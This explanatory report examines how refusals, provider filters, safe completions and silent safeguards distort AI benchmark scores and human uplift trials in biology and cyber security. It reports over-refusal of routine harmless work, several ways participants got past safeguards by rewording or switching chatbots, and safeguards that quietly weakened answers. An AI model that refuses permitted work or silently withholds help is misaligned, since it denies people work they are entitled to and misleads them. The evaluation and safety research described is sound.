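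Most of the refused MedQA questions were not especially hard. Fable 5 missed 258 questions, refusing 222 and answering 36 incorrectly. All three comparison models answered the same 215 of those 258 correctly. At most 36 of the 215 were questions Fable 5 got wrong, so it refused at least 179 questions that every other model answered correctly. If Fable 5 could also have answered those 179 correctly, its true score would be at least 94%, and the answered-only score would be less than three points too high.

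Those three points still matter to the comparison. Okonkwo and colleagues say that Fable 5 matched or beat every other model on the questions it answered, but they compared its score on those questions with the other models' scores on the whole test. A fair comparison would score all four models on the 1,051 questions that Fable 5 answered. On the other text benchmarks, the comparison models had trouble with more of the questions that Fable 5 missed, so the questions it refused may have been harder.

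On RareBench, which asks for diagnoses of rare diseases, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases and gave six usable answers. Its published score for naming the right disease first was 0.36%, or four of the 1,122 cases. Counting only the six usable answers would raise the score to 67%, but neither figure is a sensible estimate of diagnostic skill. When the researchers reworded the prompt for the refused cases, the model answered 104 of them and put the right disease first in 39.4% of those. That was higher than the other models' 21% to 28% on the full set, but Okonkwo and colleagues warn that the 104 cases were not a representative sample.

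Refusals can also be inconsistent. RareBench includes three cases of Marfan syndrome from the same source. Fable 5 answered two and refused the third. The study ran each question only once, so it doesn't show how many refusals would have changed on a second attempt.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) offers one reason why refusals need not correlate with task difficulty. The benchmark contains 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 "red-team" tasks that conceal a hazard in the attached data. In one routine task, the model is asked for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as in antivenom research. In one red-team task, it is asked how to produce and purify a protein, and it can discover that the protein is toxic only by analysing the attached sequence file. The researchers ran 16 configurations three times each on every task. Each configuration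 paired a model with a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions.

Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the concealed hazards. Nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than concealed hazards. Configurations that refused many routine tasks also refused many hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91, which suggests a common trigger. Wintermute and colleagues think the trigger is wording, such as "pathogen" or "immune evasion".

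The study's routine tasks were full of alarming words and its hazardous ones avoided them, which made this result likely. The study shows that the wording of a task can affect refusals more than the underlying biology does, but not that safeguards would refuse harmless research more often than an openly dangerous request. In a capability benchmark, a model may refuse easy questions simply because they mention a frightening organism, and the answered-only score will then be too low.

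### Blocks that come before any reasoning

Most refusals in BioSecBench-Refusal came from the provider's filters rather than the model. For example, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks given to GPT-5.5, while the model itself refused 4%. When a filter blocks the prompt, the model never works on the task, so the transcript contains no evidence of what it could have done.

The filter also hides how often the model would have refused. Only 60% of the routine tasks reached GPT-5.5, and it refused 4% of the total, or about 7% of those it received. It might have refused a larger share of the blocked tasks, since they probably looked more alarming. A tester who switches off the filter therefore can't assume that only 4% of tasks would still end in refusal.

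Some filters block an answer after the model has started writing it. Okonkwo and colleagues counted 305 refusals by Fable 5 on the text version of MedXpertQA, a set of specialist medical questions. Of these, 266 were empty, and the other 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning that the system had blocked. Someone with access to the blocked text could have checked whether the reasoning in those 39 was sound.

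In their benchmark, Wang and colleagues separated refusals by the model from blocks by a filter. Filters produced all the refusals recorded for Anthropic's models, 99.4% of those for OpenAI's and 97.4% of those for Google's. All nine refusals recorded for xAI's Grok models came from the models themselves. Scores from deployed models may therefore differ between companies partly because the companies run different filters.

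### A ranking that depends on the rule

BioSecBench-Function contains 111 evaluations made from published data on viruses, bacteria and toxins. An evaluation might give the system laboratory measurements of a virus variant and ask whether it escapes a particular antibody. The system works without internet access, and a program checks its answer against a fixed key. Wang and colleagues tested 22 configurations of models and harnesses three times on every evaluation, for 7,326 runs.

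They report two pass rates, each calculated per evaluation and then averaged across evaluations. The endpoint pass rate is an answered-only score, the share of correct runs among those that didn't end in refusal. The overall pass rate is an all-items score, the share of all runs that were correct.

| Configuration | Runs refused | Endpoint pass rate | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code | 17% | 50.3% | 42.3% |
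| Claude Opus 4.8 with PI | 31% | 44.6% | 31% |
| Grok 4.6 with Grok Build | 0.6% | 44.1% | 44.1% |

Opus 5 led on endpoint pass rate, but Grok 4.6 led on overall pass rate because it refused almost nothing. Opus 4.8 fell from third place to eleventh. Counting refusals as failures lowered the pass rate by seven points on average, but the reduction ranged from zero to 14 points across configurations, so no single adjustment would make their scores comparable.

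Neither table shows whether Opus 5 or Grok 4.6 is better at this work. Opus 5's true score could be anywhere from 42.3%, if it would have failed every run that the filter blocked, to about 59%, if it would have solved them all. Opus 5 is probably stronger, since it would have needed to solve only a small share of the blocked runs to overtake Grok's 44.1%.

The harness also affected how often models refused. Opus 5 had 57 refused runs out of 333 with Claude Code and only 31 with another harness, Mini-SWE-Agent. On evaluations about how easily a pathogen spreads, Opus 4.8 had similar overall pass rates with the PI harness (38%) and Claude Code (36%), but its endpoint pass rate, which excludes refused runs, was 100% with PI and 58% with Claude Code. The endpoint rates differed because the PI runs ended in refusal on tasks that the Claude Code runs attempted and got wrong.

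Refusals also distorted the comparison between subjects. Averaged over all configurations, the endpoint pass rate was 64.9% for evaluations on pathogen transmission and 27.9% for those on virulence and toxicity. The overall pass rates were much closer, at 38.1% and 24.8%. Wang and colleagues withhold the refusal rates by subject for security reasons, but judging from these pass rates, filters seem to have blocked work on transmission far more often. A developer who looked only at overall pass rates would underestimate how much better the models were at transmission, one of the more worrying subjects.

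Wang and colleagues conclude that refusals confound their measure of capability and that the resulting error can't be corrected. That seems right for comparisons between models, where the size of the error varies from one configuration to the next. For a single model, at least the direction of the error is known, because counting refusals as failures can only lower the score. The published results don't show how accurate the model would have been on the tasks it refused.

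### One refusal can end a long task

An agentic task requires a model to take many steps, such as running programs and reading the results. Wintermute and colleagues point out that a refusal at any step can make the whole attempt fail. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of refusing at each step, independent of the others. It would have an 82% chance of getting through a 10-step task without refusing, but only a 36% chance of getting through a 50-step task. Longer tasks also tend to be harder, so dropping refused runs would remove many of the hard tasks and leave a score that came mostly from short ones.

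The starkest example comes from cyber security. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran models on Cybench, a set of 39 capture-the-flag challenges, with three attempts at each. Their software stopped an attempt at the first refusal it detected and scored the attempt as a failure unless the model had already solved the challenge. The table gives their refusal counts and success rates. The answered-only scores are calculated from those counts.

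| Model | Refused (of 117 attempts) | Solved | All-items score | Answered-only score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 93 | 79.5% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 77 | 65.8% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 11 | 9.4% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 117 | 0 | 0% | none |

Luna and Terra are smaller models than Sol. On the all-items score, Luna appears to be the best hacker in the GPT-5.6 family and Sol appears almost harmless. The answered-only score reverses the order. Fable 5 refused every attempt before using any tools, so it has no answered-only score. Kassianik and colleagues attribute its 0% all-items score to a filter rather than a lack of ability.

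The answered-only scores may be too high. The researchers counted an attempt as a refusal only if it failed, and their software looked for apologies and statements of inability as well as statements of policy. A model that tried, got stuck and wrote that it couldn't continue might have been counted as refusing, and removing such attempts raises its score. This probably explains little of Sol's result, because Sol averaged only 1.4 tool calls per attempt and so usually stopped almost at once. It could explain more of Terra's result, because Terra averaged about 16. Sol's perfect score is also based on only 11 attempts.

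Results varied greatly with the type of task. Kassianik and colleagues also tested the models on defensive work, having them use a company's security logs to investigate attacks. Fable 5 earned 88.4% of the available points, and the software flagged refusals in only 5 of its 93 attempts. A single "cyber score" that mixed offensive and defensive tasks would depend heavily on the proportion of each.

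Testers don't agree on what counts as a refusal mid-task. In BioSecBench-Function, providers sometimes blocked one tool call but let the model continue. Wang and colleagues didn't count this as a refusal because the run still produced an answer to grade. If that answer was wrong, the run counted as an ordinary failure under both of their measures, even though the block might have caused the error.

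### Answers that withhold without refusing

Both marking rules assume that a tester can tell a refusal from an attempt. That has become harder since OpenAI changed its safety training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how the company trained GPT-5 to answer in full, to decline and suggest alternatives, or to give a safe completion, which offers general guidance but leaves out the details that would let someone act on it.

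In the reinforcement learning stage, each response earns a reward of

$$r = h \times s$$

Here $h$ is a score for helpfulness and $s$ a score for safety, both between 0 and 1. A seriously unsafe response gets no reward, however useful it is, while a safe but general one can still get a good reward. The model therefore learns to be as helpful as it can within the company's policy.

Yuan and colleagues describe a request for the electrical specifications needed to set off a firework from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 worked out the numbers. GPT-5 withheld them, referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered a circuit template without values. The team also tested safe-completion training on 620 prompts related to biological risk. When they changed only the safety training, the model trained on safe completions was as safe as the one trained to refuse, and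 about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale.

That is a better result for most users, but it can distort a benchmark score. If a question asks for a particular quantity or missing step and the model deliberately stays general, the grader will mark the answer wrong. Because the model hasn't refused, the question still counts in the answered-only score. In the invented example, replacing the 60 refusals with vague answers that earn no marks would make both scores 45%, with no refusals left to exclude. The model would then appear less capable than it is. Multiple-choice questions leave less room for this, since the model has to pick an option.

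A generous grader that gave each vague answer a fifth of a mark would score the example at 51%. *Beyond Recall* (2026), a study of AI personalisation, shows how graders can be generous even when they have a written marking scheme. It checked 192 responses in which models declined to answer because they lacked information. The intended mark was 1, but AI graders gave 9.4% of the responses 2 or more. They were more generous when the response recited related facts. Those models weren't refusing for safety reasons, but a safe completion also tends to contain related facts.

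Graders can also disagree about whether a vague answer counts as a refusal. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of refusals in biology, uses a jury of three models to judge whether a response contains the specific information that the user requested. Generic or neighbouring information counts as a refusal, while a partial but substantive answer counts as an answer. This is a sensible way to spot safe completions, but it doesn't test whether the information is correct. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) found that 79% of the 210 safety benchmarks it reviewed relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail results rather than graded scores.

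Fable 5's fallback causes a different problem: an older model answers the blocked requests, so the score combines two models' answers. Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes model rankings, tested Fable 5 with this fallback switched on and found that Claude Opus 4.8 was used on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. If an older model answered the 60 refused questions in the invented example and got 40% of them right, the combined score would be 57%. That is close to the true 60% only because the older model happened to be nearly as good on those questions.

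Testers who use Anthropic's API have to switch on the fallback themselves, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*; otherwise the request ends in refusal. This probably explains why Okonkwo and colleagues, who had expected Opus 4.8 to take over, found that all 1,945 refused requests were still attributed to Fable 5. Testers of Fable 5 had to choose between a "pure" score, free of Opus 4.8's answers, and a "practical" one that reflected what customers would get, so two honest testers could publish different scores for the same model.

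Safeguards that make answers worse without telling the user are the hardest to detect. Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards that "limit Claude's effectiveness" on requests about developing advanced language models, according to the system card quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*. The company soon replaced them with a visible classifier, according to an 11 June 2026 update to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. The hidden safeguards applied to AI development, not to biology or hacking. While they were active, a test of AI development could have produced a low score with no refusals, and neither marking rule would have shown why.

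### Why a deployed model's score needs a date

A provider can change its filters at any time without changing the model or its name. BioTIER makes such changes visible. It has 398 prompts that a model should refuse when they come from the general public, and 144 that it should answer, including harmless questions about sensitive subjects such as virology. Marshall and colleagues ran each prompt ten times on 52 models, then repeated the test on four of them in July 2026 with the same prompts and grading.

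Three of the four models had changed within weeks. On the prompts that models should refuse, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's fell from 80.2% to 68.0%. Claude Opus 4.8's stayed at 95%. None of Gemini's refusals came from a filter in the first test, but almost all of them did in the second, so Google had probably added a filter or tightened an existing one. No model's score for answering harmless prompts changed by more than about two points.

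SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of harmless prompts on 29 October and 56.7% on 5 November, while still refusing about 99% of hazardous prompts. Over roughly the same period, Grok 4.7's refusal rate on hazardous prompts fell from 88.5% to about 80%. SecureBio traced both changes to how many requests filters blocked. Anthropic's model card for Fable and Mythos 5.2, published four days after the second Opus test, mentions continuing work to reduce false alarms from its classifiers.

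A change of this size could easily be mistaken for progress on a capability benchmark. Suppose a biology benchmark had questions much like BioTIER's harmless prompts, and Opus 5.5 would get 60% of them right if it answered them all. If accuracy were the same on refused and answered questions, the all-items score would have risen from 22% on 29 October to 34% a week later, with no change in the model's knowledge. The answered-only score would have stayed at 60%, but only because of the assumption about accuracy. If the filter had begun to let through harder questions, the answered-only score would have fallen.

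Results can depend on the user's account as well as the date. Kassianik and colleagues kept separate results for the GPT-5.6 models from before and after their account passed an OpenAI verification check in July 2026.

A helpful-only model run without filters is less affected by these changes, because its weights stay the same until somebody retrains them. A deployed model's score describes the model and its filters on a particular day. If a developer ran a benchmark on Opus 5.5 in late October and started a laboratory trial with it in early November, both reports would name the same model, but the trial participants would have met fewer refusals.

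## Which model variants the expensive studies used

Refusals reduce measured capability less in a study with human participants than in a benchmark. A person who meets a refusal can rephrase the request or open another chatbot, and organisers usually choose harmless tasks, which trigger fewer refusals. An anchor study may therefore capture most of what a model can do even with some safeguards on, while the same safeguards greatly lower the model's benchmark score. Readers need to know which version of the model produced each result to judge whether a study and a score can be matched, but published accounts often leave this out.

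### Two planning studies from 2024

Two early studies of biological risk made opposite choices about safeguards. Both tested planning on paper, with no laboratory work.

RAND, an American research organisation, had 36 people of mixed experience plan a biological attack. Some had only the internet, and others also had the then-public version of one of two language models. Compared with internet-only plans, plans scored slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other, but neither difference was statistically significant. Participants reported trouble with the models' refusals.

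For a study published in January 2024, OpenAI used a research-only version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards. Fifty experts and 50 students answered questions about creating a biological threat, and their answers were scored for accuracy and completeness on ten-point scales. Access to the model raised the experts' scores by 0.88 points for accuracy and 0.82 for completeness, and the students' scores by 0.25 and 0.41. OpenAI did not find a statistically significant effect overall, though both groups scored higher with the model on both measures.

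RAND's result may mean that the models had little information that would help an attacker, or that they had it but refused to provide it. RAND could have distinguished between these explanations by giving a second group of participants a less restricted version of the same models, but it had no such group. Refusals can explain much less of the result in OpenAI's study, so its small gains are better evidence of how much GPT-4 could help.

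The two results therefore support different claims. RAND's result is evidence about what an attacker could have got from public chatbots at the time, with their safeguards in place. OpenAI's result bears on an inability argument, which has to hold without safeguards. Plotting both on one chart of "uplift" against benchmark scores would mix the two claims, even though the studies appeared in the same year and addressed much the same threat.

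### The Active Site trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest laboratory study of this kind in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus language models. Participants came to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

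Staff gave participants safety training and a general four-hour course on using language models, but no protocols and no explanation of the equipment. Participants had to work out which materials they needed from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and commented on its design but had no authority over it.

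The five tasks together model reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. After a warm-up exercise with pipettes, participants tried to grow human cells and transfer them to fresh containers three times, to assemble two plasmids (small rings of DNA), and to make cells produce adeno-associated virus, which researchers commonly use to carry genes. The final task was to measure the amount of a particular RNA in a sample. The main outcome was success at all three middle tasks, which Hong and colleagues call the core sequence. The table gives completion rates from the paper and from Active Site's own summary of the trial.

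| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| Core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% |

In the last row, four people succeeded with models and five without, so two more successes with models would have reversed the order. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They could not show either that the models helped with the core sequence or that the models made no difference.

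After the trial, the researchers fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence alone, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. These ranges include no effect, but they make a fivefold gain very unlikely. The group with language models also showed other signs of a modest benefit, doing better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked and succeeding at cell culture about six days sooner on average.

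The results fell short of experts' expectations. In a separate survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of participants with models would complete the core sequence, compared with 12% of those without. Part of the shortfall came from how people used the models. Four in ten never uploaded an image, though a photograph of struggling cells might have led to useful advice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models also made mistakes, often giving wrong DNA sequences for the cloning task.

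One of the trial's authors argues, in a post for METR, that a trial like this measures a model's ability and its users' skill together, and so may understate what more practised users could achieve. He puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, compared with two leading biology benchmarks at about $0.4 million for VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a broader set of biology questions. The price gap at the design stage is therefore smaller than in SecureBio's estimates, but the benchmarks are still far cheaper to repeat. The trial needed four people's full attention for more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running.

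### Which versions the Active Site participants used

Participants in the model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and could switch between them freely. The models available at the start included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. OpenAI's models generated about 42% of the model-written text, Google's 33% and Anthropic's 26%.

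Hong and colleagues state that the models ran without safety classifiers, and Active Site's summary repeats this in a footnote. Neither account describes the models as helpful-only, and the paper's methods and appendices never mention refusals. Participants therefore most likely used models that had no classifiers but kept their refusal training. Participants also received GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 when the companies released them, and it would be surprising if two companies had given helpful-only versions of new flagship models to dozens of novices on launch day.

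It is less clear which benchmark scores should be compared with this result. Hong and colleagues chose the models for their scores on VCT, ProtocolQA and a set of cloning problems, as reported in a 2025 paper by Lennart Justen. They do not say whether those scores came from deployed models, models without classifiers or some other version. They also do not fully describe the variants used in their own study, so readers cannot tell from their paper alone whether the two match.

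Even with full disclosure, no single benchmark score would describe the treatment, because the set of models changed and participants decided which to use for what. Averaging the scores, weighted by how much text each company's models produced, would assume that a long answer about pipettes mattered as much as a short one that fixed a failed experiment.

Refusals probably explain little of why models with such high benchmark scores gave novices so little help. Refusals on the benchmarks would have lowered the scores and made the gap look smaller than it was. They also can't have been very common on VCT, where o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists. Refusals during the trial could have reduced the help people received, but the tasks were harmless and the filters were off, so the effect was probably small. Hong and colleagues point to causes that seem more important. Benchmark questions come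 from experts and use technical terms, while novices may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong.

That judgement is an inference, but the team logged participants' conversations, so someone with access could test it by counting the refusals and checking which tasks they interrupted. Counting would be harder for the last part of the trial, because GPT-5's safe completions can leave out details without a visible refusal.

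The upper limit of 2.62 therefore applies only to beginners doing harmless work with mid-2025 models that could probably still refuse. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Using the trial in an inability argument for a helpful-only model would require further evidence that refusals were rare.

### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, researchers at the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and elsewhere studied 57 novices working at a computer. Ten had backgrounds such as English or film and answered questions both with and without language models. The other 47 had scientific or technical training and could program, and each typically did one long task under one condition. Some participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts, which would have made them better than most beginners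 at getting useful answers.

The study's main result is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure appears to be an odds ratio, which compares the chance of success divided by the chance of failure in each group. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of roughly 3.4. The Active Site trial's 1.42 is a ratio of success rates, so the comparable figure from this study is 3.4.

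On VCT, novices with models scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without them and 22.2% for experts who had only the internet. Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. On a test of molecular biology techniques, for example, the models scored 49.2% and the novices 25.3%. People evidently didn't get all the help the models could give, much as in the Active Site laboratory.

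Participants used models with at least some safeguards. They accessed o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others through a shared tool, with Claude Opus 4 added during the study. The researchers refer to the models' safeguards throughout and never describe a helpful-only version, but they don't say whether external classifiers were running.

They report that 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty getting around those safeguards. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nobody asked participants directly about refusals. After each task, participants wrote notes on what had helped or frustrated them, and a language model searched the notes for complaints about safeguards. It found complaints from 10.4% of participants, and the 89.6% is everyone else. A participant who met refusals but forgot to mention them would count as having had little difficulty.

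The automated reading also looks unreliable on refusals. It applied a separate refusal label to the notes of 24.7% of participants with models and 22.1% of those without. Notes from participants without models should contain no model refusals, so the label must have mostly picked up something else.

The researchers' data show that the safeguards of mid-2025 seldom stopped people from getting help with benchmark questions. This is a narrower claim than their conclusion that safeguards hardly hinder dangerous use of models in biology. Many of the questions look like ordinary laboratory problems, and the safeguards might have blocked open requests for help with a weapon much more often.

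### When the same models meet refusals differently

The study's long-form virology task shows how a mismatch can arise even when participants use models similar to those benchmarked alone. The task is a six-part design problem with a 13-hour limit. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports scores for novices with the internet, novices with models, and four models working alone: o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Each model attempted every part ten times, and refusals scored zero.

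Two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts. This lowered the average score for models alone, and the task became one of only two in the study where novices with models beat that average. Suppose two models refuse everything and score zero, while the other two each score 80%. The four together average 40%, so a novice who scores 53% with a model's help would appear to have improved on the models, despite doing far worse than either model that answered.

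If one model refused, the participants could switch to another in the same tool, so a refusal that reduced the model's score to zero might delay a person by only a minute. Refusals therefore affected the models' results much more than the participants', even though the two measurements involved overlapping sets of models with safeguards.

Other differences also complicate the comparison. The human participants received a published paper describing the task's central method, while the models had to find the literature themselves. The instructions for people also left out a section that accounted for three of the ten marking criteria in the last part, so the researchers marked people on seven criteria and models on all ten.

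This was also the only one of the eight sets of tasks where access to models did not help. Novices with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that the supplied paper already gave novices most of the help a model would have given. Refusals may also have contributed, since two of the models often refused when they worked alone, but the published results do not separate the two causes.

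### How people cope with a refusal

A benchmark usually gives a model one chance at each question, while a participant in a trial can try another chatbot after a refusal. Suppose three chatbots each refuse 40% of the requests in some subject. A benchmark run on any one of them would get no answer to 40% of its questions. If the chatbots refuse independently, a participant who tries all three is refused by all of them only 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064).

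Real chatbots do not refuse independently, because the same alarming words tend to trigger refusals in all of them. If they refused exactly the same requests, switching would not help, and the participant would still be stuck 40% of the time. The actual rate for any real set of models is somewhere between these figures, depending on how much the companies' safeguards overlap.

Rewording a refused question helps for a similar reason. Much over-refusal is triggered by a word or phrase in a harmless question, and someone who only wants to know why some cells have died will often ask again in plainer terms without thinking of it as getting around a safeguard. The time lost this way would hardly affect the results of the 156-hour Active Site trial, but it might affect those of a planning exercise that lasted an afternoon.

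People cope less well when they do not know that a model is withholding something. A user who gets an outright refusal knows to look elsewhere, but a vague or misleading answer can make the user more confident in the wrong approach. The Scale AI and SecureBio team suggest that such answers might deter misuse better than refusals do. They also make trial results harder to interpret, because a trial could find low uplift without any refusals to alert participants or researchers that the models were withholding details. Comparing models offers some protection, since conflicting answers show that something is wrong. In the team's study, 83% of participants with models checked some of the answers they got, and about half expressed doubt over which model to believe.

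The number of models available therefore matters almost as much as the version. Refusals will affect the results more in a trial that limits people to one deployed model than in one that offers several. RAND's participants had access to one model at most, which may be one reason refusals caused them more trouble.

### What harmless tasks leave out

Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen, so wet-lab trials use surrogate tasks, which are harmless but chosen because they need the same skills. The Active Site trial used an adeno-associated virus that cannot reproduce by itself, a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli* and human cells that had tested free of pathogens. Hong and colleagues also kept the tasks separate, so participants never carried one product through the whole procedure. The *E. coli* experiment in the Los Alamos pilot was also a surrogate task.

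In a trial with surrogate tasks, a deployed model may behave almost like a helpful-only one because the questions appear harmless. For example, a refusal-trained model will normally answer a question about growing a common cell line, which is routine work for a biology student. The same model might refuse if the question named a dangerous virus, even though the technique was the same.

An inability argument depends on how much the model could help if nothing held it back. A trial with a harmless task suits this argument because participants can use the model's skills without running into refusals. The same trial overstates the danger of the deployed model, because a real attacker would face refusals that the volunteers did not.

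The benchmark paired with the trial may not have this advantage. VCT asks about virology in technical terms, and written tests of biological risk often name pathogens. A developer could use one deployed model, with identical settings, for both the trial and the benchmark, and find that it answered almost everything in the laboratory but refused a third of the test. Both results would carry the same model label, but the benchmark score would understate the model's ability because of the refusals.

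Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to show that a surrogate task predicts performance on the dangerous task it replaces. They propose describing every task along a common set of dimensions, calculating how similar any two tasks are, and first testing whether results carry over between similar tasks. This would be better than choosing tasks by intuition. Likelihood of refusal should be one of the dimensions, because two tasks can require the same skills and still get different responses from a deployed model.

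In their advice on experimental design, however, they recommend that participants use the interface that people would have in real life, which for most products means a model with its safeguards on. They also list conditions that researchers should fix in advance because these can raise uplift, including training for participants, extra software tools, fine-tuning and more computing time for each answer. The list does not mention safeguards, so a team could follow it and publish a study without recording whether the model could refuse requests.

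Newer filters weaken the assumption that surrogate tasks avoid refusals. Wintermute and colleagues found that deployed models can refuse even routine biology, probably because of its wording. A phrase like "virus production" could trigger such a filter even when the virus is harmless. If researchers repeated the Active Site trial today with deployed models, the results might reflect the filters as much as the models' capabilities.

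### Smaller trials and trials with experts

The Los Alamos pilot had only about ten participants and found some sign of a benefit from the model, but no statistically significant difference. This result is too imprecise to be a basis for relating scores to uplift, whichever version the participants used. The pilot is more useful for showing that staff with no laboratory background can safely attempt such a task under observation.

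Anthropic's novice trials for Claude Opus 4 found a notable gain in planning how to acquire a biological weapon. This contributed to its choice of stricter safeguards for that model, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. In late 2025, Anthropic reported that people with doctoral-level training did 1.97 times as well on a virus-reconstruction exercise with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone.

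A larger set of results came with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. In trials with 33 participants with similar training, those who used models averaged 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for those who had only the internet, a statistically significant difference. No plan was fully workable. The trials were again exercises on paper, so they did not test the manual work that most of the Active Site novices failed to complete.

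The model variant matters more in these trials than in any laboratory study, because participants worked on virology and catastrophic scenarios themselves rather than on harmless substitutes. A deployed model would probably decline much of that work. The size of the gain suggests that the models answered freely, though participants could also have gained from help with the less sensitive parts. If participants had a helpful-only model, the result should be compared with a helpful-only benchmark score. Comparing it with the public version's score would make a low benchmark result look far more dangerous than it is.

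Participants in expert trials also handle poor answers differently from those in novice trials. Someone with a doctorate is more likely to spot a mistake, reword a question precisely or notice a skipped step. The same model with the same safeguards may therefore help an expert more than a beginner. A gap between two trials could come from the participants, the task or the model version, and there are too few trials to separate these causes statistically.

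### Cyber security

In cyber security, simulated computer networks serve some of the same purpose as laboratory trials in biology. A model works through a long attack on several connected machines. This test is more expensive than a single capture-the-flag exercise and closer to a real intrusion, though usually no human user takes part.

In OpenAI's 2025 tests of gpt-oss, the team ran both the original model and the retrained version on both kinds of test, so the same version can be compared across them. This removes one source of error, but every version scored zero on the networks without hints, so we can't tell from those results how success on a network rises with success on the exercises.

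In 2025 the choice of version hardly affected OpenAI's cyber tests, because its models rarely refused them. By the summer of 2026 the choice could determine the result, as the capture-the-flag scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 showed. A model has even more chances to refuse during a long attack on a simulated network. A tester who ran such an attack with the public version of either model would probably learn little about its skill, and could not reliably pair the result with capture-the-flag scores from a version with fewer safeguards.

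### Matched, mismatched and undisclosed pairs

The table sorts the main pairs by what is known about the model versions on each side. The first two rows describe what would happen if someone paired the 2024 studies with the kind of score named in the third column.

| Expensive study | Version used | Cheap score beside it | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND planning study, 2024 | Public models, with refusals | Any score from a helpful-only model | Mismatched |
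| OpenAI planning study, 2024 | Research-only GPT-4 with weaker safeguards | Any score from the public GPT-4 | Mismatched |
| Laboratory trial with 153 novices, 2025 | Classifiers off, probably still refusal-trained | VCT, ProtocolQA and cloning scores, version not stated | Undisclosed |
| Novices on the long-form virology task, 2025 | Several models with safeguards, free switching | Four models alone, refusals scored zero | Similar models, but refusals affected the two sides unequally |
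| gpt-oss on simulated networks, 2025 | Original and retrained versions | Capture-the-flag scores from the same versions | Matched, but every network score was zero without hints |

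## How a mismatch distorts the relation between score and harm

Safeguards can lower a model's benchmark score, the uplift that participants get from it, or both. If they lower one more than the other, a line fitted to scores and uplift has the wrong slope. That line can overstate or understate the danger of a new model, depending on which measure fell more and which version of the new model the developer tests. If companies also put stricter safeguards on stronger models, the line can be almost flat and make a good benchmark look useless.

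### The slope of the fitted line

The error is easiest to see with a perfect benchmark, one whose score would rise in exact proportion to uplift if safeguards withheld nothing. Four quantities describe this case:

- $c$ is the score a model would get with nothing withheld.
- $b$ is the uplift that goes with each point of that score, so the uplift with nothing withheld is $bc$.
- $p$ is the share of the model's ability that reaches the benchmark.
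- $q$ is the share that reaches the participants in the anchor study.

Uplift here is a difference in percentage points (the success rate with the model minus the rate without it), not a ratio. The benchmark records a score of $pc$, and the anchor study records an uplift of $qbc$. If $p$ and $q$ are the same for every model in the fit, the points lie on a straight line through zero, with slope

$$\frac{qbc}{pc} = b\,\frac{q}{p}$$

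The developer wants to learn $b$. The line is too shallow if participants get a smaller share of the ability than the benchmark measures, and too steep if they get a larger share. Either way, every point lies exactly on the line, so a good fit is not evidence that the slope is right.

For a helpful-only model that answers everything, $p$ is 1. For a deployed model, $p$ depends on how testers mark refusals. In the earlier invented benchmark, where the true score is 60%, $p$ is 0.75 if refusals count as wrong and 1.07 if testers drop them. A value above 1 means the score overstates what the model can do.

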